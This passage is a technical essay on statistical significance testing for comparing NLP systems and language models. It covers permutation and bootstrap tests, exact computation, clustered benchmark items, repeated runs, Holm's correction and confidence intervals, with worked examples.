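The bootstrap and randomization rest on different arguments, even when they give the same p-value. The bootstrap treats the test set as representative of a population of items and estimates how the difference between systems would vary across test sets. Randomization does not require a population. Riezler and Maxwell concluded that only the bootstrap formally allows inferences about one.

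This contrast is overstated. If the items are a random sample, Pitman's open form of the permutation test also supports a conclusion about the population. If somebody picked the items by hand, a bootstrap program will still produce a p-value, but how far the result applies to other items depends on how representative the selection is, which neither test can determine.

The methods also reject different null hypotheses, since the permutation test's is stronger than equal averages. Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2024) show in *Randomization Inference* that the test is still exact for equal averages if equal averages imply that the differences are symmetric about zero, as in Pitman's open form.

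When answers are scored right or wrong, the difference between two systems on an item can only be +1, 0 or −1. If the systems are equally accurate, +1 and −1 are equally probable, so the distribution of differences is symmetric around zero, as the permutation test requires. This holds even if system A is better at arithmetic and B at history, because on a question drawn at random from the whole population, each is equally likely to be the only one that is right. The permutation test is therefore an exact test of equal accuracy, provided that the items are independent draws.

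For graded scores, the permutation test can exceed its nominal error rate even when two systems have equal averages. Suppose A beats B by 1 point on 90% of items and loses by 9 points on the other 10%, so that their averages are equal. A test set of ten items has a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) of including none of the heavy losses, in which case A wins all ten items and the p-value is 2/1,024. A researcher who takes this result as evidence that A has the higher average will be wrong on about a third of such test sets. The bootstrap and the t test fail in the same way, because ten small wins give no information about the rare losses. With 100 such items, the permutation test's error rate falls to about 7%.

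### Studentized tests

When a test's null hypothesis is narrower than the researcher's question, a general remedy is to divide the difference by an estimate of its standard error and recompute both for every rearrangement. Statisticians call this studentizing, after Student's t test. Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, developed it as a general correction for unpaired samples, where the ordinary permutation test can fail no matter how much data there is.

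Suppose two systems answered different sets of questions, of sizes $m$ and $n$, and their scores have variances $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$. In large samples, the variance of the difference between their averages is

$$\text{in reality: } \frac{\sigma_A^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{after shuffling: } \frac{\sigma_A^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{m}.$$

Shuffling scores between systems A and B can give the wrong variance for the difference between their averages, because it in effect divides each system's variance by the other's sample size. If A has 20 scores with a variance of 4, and B has 80 with a variance of 1, the true variance of the difference is 0.2125, but shuffling gives 0.1. A test at the 5% level would then reject about 18% of the time when the averages are equal. The two variances agree only if the samples are the same size or the scores are equally variable.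 Studentizing corrects for this by dividing each difference, real or shuffled, by its estimated standard error. The test remains exact if the two distributions are identical, and in large samples it is also valid when only the averages are equal.

For paired data, Amro and Pauly (2016), in *Permuting Incomplete Paired Data*, credit earlier statisticians with a studentized test that has the same two properties. But for the mean difference between two systems on the same items, studentizing changes nothing. If $S$ is the sum of the differences and $Q$ the sum of their squares, the t statistic satisfies

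$$t^2 = \frac{(n-1)S^2}{nQ - S^2}.$$

Swapping outputs changes the total $S$ but not $Q$, so a rearrangement with a larger $S$ always has a larger $t$. The tests based on $S$ and $t$ therefore count the same rearrangements and give the same p-value. This means the ordinary paired test on a mean already has the large-sample protection that studentizing provides.

Studentizing can matter for scores that are not averages. In Yeh's example, it should make the p-value for precision more accurate, because the standard error would reflect the number of responses in each rearrangement.

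### The 2018 guide

By 2018, NLP researchers had a choice of sound tests but often used none. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2018) surveyed the long papers at the 2017 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main conference. Of 180 experimental papers, 63 reported a significance test, and 21 of these did not name the test. The t test was the most common, used in 17 papers, while six used the bootstrap and four used a randomization or permutation test.

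The guide offers a decision tree for choosing a test. If the test statistic has a known distribution, the researcher should use a test designed for it, such as the t test. Otherwise, the tree leads to the bootstrap or randomization for small test sets, and to a test that needs no resampling, such as the sign test or Wilcoxon's, for very large ones.

The second branch is poor advice for most comparisons. It assigns the bootstrap to small test sets, where it is least accurate, as Dror and colleagues warn elsewhere in the guide. For large test sets, it saves computing time by replacing the reported score with wins or ranks, which Smucker and colleagues found can change the p-value drastically. Resampling is fast enough that researchers should rarely need to make that substitution.

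The guide also describes the bootstrap as very similar to approximate randomization, except that one samples with replacement and the other without. This is misleading because the bootstrap samples test items, while randomization samples ways of assigning outputs to systems. Each randomization includes every item exactly once, and the program can draw the same assignment twice and still be running a randomization test. A bootstrap program that drew all the items without replacement would get the original test set back every time, with the same difference between the systems. The guide's companion table, *Appendix* (Dror and Reichart, 2018), lists "bootstrap/permutation" as a single option for BLEU, the F-score and most other measures. Treating the two as interchangeable does little harm with thousands of independent sentences, but the permutation test is safer on a few dozen items.

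## Exact computation and the testing of language models, 2022–2026

For many scores, researchers no longer need to sample the swaps. *Exact Paired-Permutation Testing for Structured Test Statistics* (Zmigrod, Vieira and Cotterell, 2022) gives an algorithm that computes the exact p-value for thousands of items in a fraction of a second. The harder problems in comparing language models are now that test items are often related to one another and that a model's outputs change from run to run.

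### Counting totals instead of swaps

The $2^n$ arrangements of a test set produce far fewer distinct totals. With 1,000 sentences and differences of at most 10 words per sentence, the number of arrangements has 302 digits, but every total is a whole number between −10,000 and 10,000. The p-value depends only on how many arrangements give each total. A program can find these counts by adding one item at a time. If $d_n$ is the difference on item $n$, and $C_n(s)$ is the number of arrangements of the first $n$ items that total $s$, then

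$$C_n(s) = C_{n-1}(s-d_n) + C_{n-1}(s+d_n).$$

For the five differences in the first example (3, 2, 2, 1 and −1), the counts develop as follows:

| Items included | Totals, with the number of arrangements giving each |
|---|---|
| 1 | ±3 (1) |
| 2 | ±5 (1), ±1 (1) |
| 3 | ±7 (1), ±3 (2), ±1 (1) |
| 4 | ±8 (1), ±6 (1), ±4 (2), ±2 (3), 0 (2) |
| 5 | ±9 (1), ±7 (2), ±5 (3), ±3 (5), ±1 (5) |

The last row matches the earlier count of all 32 sign patterns.

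This way of combining distributions is a convolution. Adding items one by one takes time proportional to $GN^2$, where $N$ is the number of items and $G$ the range of possible differences on one item. A faster method is to split the items into two halves, find the distribution for each half by the same method, and combine the two with the fast Fourier transform, which turns a convolution into a simple multiplication. This takes time proportional to $GN \log(GN) \log N$.

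Zmigrod and colleagues timed both versions on scores simulated to resemble those of a part-of-speech tagger. With 10,000 sentences, the Fourier version took about 0.1 seconds, ten times faster than drawing 20,000 random rearrangements and three times faster than drawing 5,000. They knew of no earlier practical algorithm for the exact test, but the statisticians Marcello Pagano and David Tritchler had published one in 1983 that also uses the Fourier transform and avoids listing the arrangements.

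The algorithm requires whole-number scores that add up over items. For the F-score, Zmigrod and colleagues track four totals at once, the correct and incorrect answers of each system, which greatly increases the computation. Two totals would be enough, because a swap doesn't change the two systems' combined counts, so A's totals determine B's. Sampling is still the practical method for BLEU, which pools matches for word sequences of four different lengths. sacreBLEU, a standard program for computing BLEU, offers approximate randomization alongside the paired bootstrap.

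Newer tools for testing language models mostly use the older methods. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that lists every sign pattern for up to 12 items and samples patterns for larger sets. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026) recommends McNemar's test for right/wrong answers, the t test or Wilcoxon's test for graded scores, and a permutation test only for complex scores that have no standard test. If the researcher reports a mean, the permutation test is a better choice than Wilcoxon's and is now just as practical.

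### Related items

Benchmark designers often write several versions of one task, so a model that fails one version is likely to fail the others. In *FDE-Bench*, Ding, Zhan and colleagues (2026) test whether language models can configure software to run correctly on a server. Their 136 tasks belong to 14 families of 3 to 18 tasks each. To compare two models, they swap the models' results for whole families, which leaves only $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ arrangements to list.

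Gemini 3.6 Flash solved 102 tasks and the cheaper Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite solved 72. Of the 16,384 arrangements, 24 gave a difference at least that large, so p = 0.0015. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 99 tasks, three fewer than the leader, and 9,728 arrangements gave a difference at least that large, so p = 0.59.

Using families as the unit of exchange reduces power somewhat, even if the tasks within each family are independent. Suppose one model's true lead is large enough that a test with very many independent units would detect it 80% of the time. If the same tasks form 14 equal families, the chance of detecting it is about 73%. With six families it is about 44%, because the result is significant only if all six favor the same model. Both figures assume that the family averages are roughly normally distributed. Fourteen families are therefore workable, but a benchmark with six would miss many real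 differences.

In *PerfArena*, Rua, Mersha and colleagues (2026) compared the speed of programs written by 13 language models in seven programming languages, using one test set of 99 problems and another of only 10. For each pair of models, they used a bootstrap that drew whole problems, because a model's solutions to one problem in different languages are related. Speed differed significantly for 42 of the 78 pairs on the larger set, but for only 21 on the smaller one. On the smaller set, GPT-5.4 mini's programs took at least 2.6 times as long to run as the leader's on the problems both solved. Even so, no model was significantly faster than GPT-5.4 mini, because it had produced only 24 correct programs out of a possible 70, too few for a reliable comparison.

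Rua and colleagues also used a permutation test to check whether the 13 models differed at all. With more than two systems, such a test shuffles all the labels within an item instead of swapping two. Their test shuffled the labels separately for each combination of problem and language, so it did not account for the dependence that their bootstrap handled. The p-value it gave for a difference in memory use on the 10 problems, 0.02, is therefore probably too low.

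Sometimes it is better to report no p-value. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents a framework in which language models grade answers against a list of criteria. On chemistry exams, giving the grader five worked examples corrected 54 of its 819 decisions and made 32 others wrong. A sign test on these 86 changes would give p ≈ 0.02. Rao and Callison-Burch declined to use such a test because each student's answer accounted for several of the decisions. A permutation test that swapped all the decisions on a student's answer together would have solved this problem.

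### Repeated runs

A language model that samples its answers may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. If it samples independently for each question, a paired test with one answer per question is still valid, because the variation between questions already includes this noise. Averaging the scores of several answers per question reduces the noise and increases the test's power.

Randomness that affects a whole run is more serious. When a researcher trains a system twice, one copy may be better than the other on most of the test set, and a test on a single copy cannot reveal this. Clark, Dyer and colleagues (2011), in *Better Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Machine Translation*, measured the effect on systems whose final settings came from a partly random search. They repeated the search 300 times for each of two Chinese–English systems and 50 times for each of two German–English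 systems. The p-value from approximate randomization depended heavily on which runs they compared:

| Runs compared | Chinese–English | German–English |
|---|---|---|
| High-scoring A, low-scoring B | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Median A, median B | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Low-scoring A, high-scoring B | 0.0003 | 0.003 |

B was better on average in both cases, by 1.5 and 0.2 BLEU points. A researcher with one run of each system could have reported a highly significant improvement or none.

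Clark and colleagues recommend at least three runs per system and a test that includes all of them. Their program shuffles the translations among all the runs of both systems, separately for each sentence. With five runs of each system, p-values mostly fell between 0.001 and 0.034 for the Chinese–English pair, but still ranged from 0.001 to 0.38 for the German–English pair.

This shuffle breaks up the runs, so if one run of A is good throughout, its translations are scattered between the systems and its advantage largely averages out. The shuffled differences then vary less than real differences between runs would. To test whether one training method is better than another on a fixed test set, the program should shuffle whole runs. Three runs of each system can form only 20 arrangements, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. Four runs of each lower it to 2/70 = 0.029, so four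 is the minimum for significance at the 0.05 level.

With several outputs per item, a researcher must also choose between swapping the two systems' averages on each item and shuffling all the individual outputs within the item. These methods can give very different results. Suppose two systems answer five questions 20 times each. A is always right on three of the questions and always wrong on the other two, and B is the reverse. Swapping averages gives p = 1, because a 3–2 split is as even as five questions allow. Shuffling the individual answers gives p ≈ 0.008, because random shuffling would rarely give either system 60 or more of the 100 correct answers.

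The small p-value is evidence only that the systems behave differently on these five questions. Repeating the same five, however many times, gives no evidence that A would do better on other questions. Swapping the averages is the right method for testing that. Wein, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *Follow the leader(board) with confidence*, use a bootstrap version of the other approach, pooling both systems' responses to an item and redrawing from the pool. In their simulations with 1,000 items and five responses to each, the estimated p-values depended strongly on how they sampled the responses.

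### Many comparisons

Chinchor and colleagues compared 15 systems, which make $15 \times 14/2 = 105$ pairs. If all 15 were equally good and the 105 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false finding at the 0.05 level would be $1 - 0.95^{105} = 0.995$.

But the tests are not independent, because each system appears in 14 of the pairs. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good language models, which make six pairs. At least one pair differed significantly in 19.2% of the simulations, whereas the formula for independent tests gives 26.5%. For 15 equally good systems, the true figure is about 82% if their scores are roughly normal and equally correlated, which is lower than the formula's 99.5% but still far too high.

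Holm's correction limits the chance of any false finding to 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. It works as follows.

1. Sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold, and treat it and all larger ones as not significant.

To see why this works, suppose $k$ of the null hypotheses are true. When the procedure reaches the first of these, at least $k$ hypotheses remain, so the threshold is at most $0.05/k$. The chance that any of the $k$ true hypotheses has a p-value below $0.05/k$ is at most 5%.

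Chandrahas applied the correction to all 36 pairs of nine language models from 2024, using their published accuracies on MMLU, a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, three were not significant after correction, including the 0.8-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All three would have been significant without it, with p-values of roughly 0.02 to 0.03. Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test because the models' answers to individual questions were not public. A paired test would probably have found more significant differences.

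The other five gaps all had a corrected p-value of 0.0036, which is 36 times 0.0001, the smallest p-value that about 10,000 rearrangements can produce. With 105 pairs, the strictest Holm threshold is 0.00048, so no difference can be significant if a program draws fewer than 2,099 rearrangements. The exact algorithm doesn't have this limit, so it is more useful for many comparisons than for one.

Instead of running separate tests, Mandujano Reyes fits one statistical model to all the scores, treating each score as the sum of an effect for the language model, an effect for the question and random noise. The method first tests whether the language models differ overall, then makes corrected comparisons between pairs. In the example, six small language models answered the same 1,497 questions, with accuracies from 23.8% to 29.1%. The overall test gave p = 0.0005, compared with 0.013 for a version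 that ignored which question each score came from.

Paired tests found five significant differences among the 15 pairs before correction and three after it. Two of those three were also significant under the statistical model. Mandujano Reyes counts the third as a narrow miss because its p-value, 0.0034, was just above the threshold of $0.05/15 = 0.0033$. But Holm's threshold for the third-smallest p-value is $0.05/13 = 0.0038$, so the two methods agree under Holm's correction.

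The statistical model also includes an effect for each subject, such as law or physics, to allow for related questions. This effect is the same for every language model, so it cancels out in a comparison of two models. If one language model is better at physics in general, its lead on one physics question predicts its lead on the next. The method does not account for this, but a permutation test that swaps the two models' scores on all of a subject's questions together would.

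### Standard errors and intervals

The simplest alternative to all these tests is a standard error. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller recommends calculating it from the differences on individual questions. If the average difference is $\bar d$, the standard error and the 95% confidence interval are

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sum (d_i - \bar d)^2}{n(n-1)}}, \qquad \bar d \pm 1.96 \times SE.$$

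When questions come in related groups, Miller adds a term for the covariance within each group. According to Mandujano Reyes, Miller found that this term could make the standard error of a model's score up to three times larger on real benchmarks.

For an average over a large test set, the confidence interval and the permutation test nearly always lead to the same conclusion, and the interval needs no resampling. The interval is less reliable on small benchmarks because it assumes the average difference is approximately normal. In a 2025 position paper, Sam Bowyer, Laurence Aitchison and Desi Ivanova advised against this assumption for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions.

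The assumption can also fail on a large benchmark when few items are discordant. Suppose two models, A and B, give equally good answers to 996 of 1,000 questions, and only A is right on the other four. The average difference is 0.004 and the standard error is 0.001997, so the interval just excludes zero, but the exact test gives p = 2/16 = 0.125.

A p-value does not measure the size of the difference between two models. If the models disagree on 10,000 of 100,000 questions and model A wins 5,100 of these, p = 0.047, but A's lead is only 0.2 percentage points. Researchers should therefore also report an interval for the difference, which Chandrahas's library calculates by bootstrap with every paired test.

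For graded scores, the permutation test can itself produce a confidence interval. The researcher subtracts a hypothesized true difference from every item's difference and repeats the test. The interval contains every value the test does not reject. In the five-item example, the differences are +3, +2, +2, +1 and −1. Subtracting anything above 3 makes them all negative, and subtracting anything below −1 makes them all positive. In both cases p = 2/32, so the range from −1 to +3 is a 93.75% confidence interval for A's true lead per item. The method assumes the differences are symmetric around the true lead, so it is unsuitable for right/wrong answers.

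Intervals also help when two tests seem to conflict. Rao and Callison-Burch compared two AI research agents, Google's Gemini DeepResearch and OpenAI DeepResearch, on 65 questions. Two language models graded the reports, and a paired permutation test with 9,999 rearrangements gave these results:

| Judge | Gemini's lead | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.073 | 0.027 to 0.117 | 0.003 |
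| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.039 | −0.025 to 0.097 | 0.219 |

Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the ranking of the two agents depends on the judge. But Gemini ranks first under both judges, and the second interval includes Gemini's lead under the first judge. A significant result under one judge and a non-significant result under the other do not show that the judges disagree. To test whether they do, a researcher would calculate Gemini's lead on each question under each judge, and then swap the two judges' results question by question.
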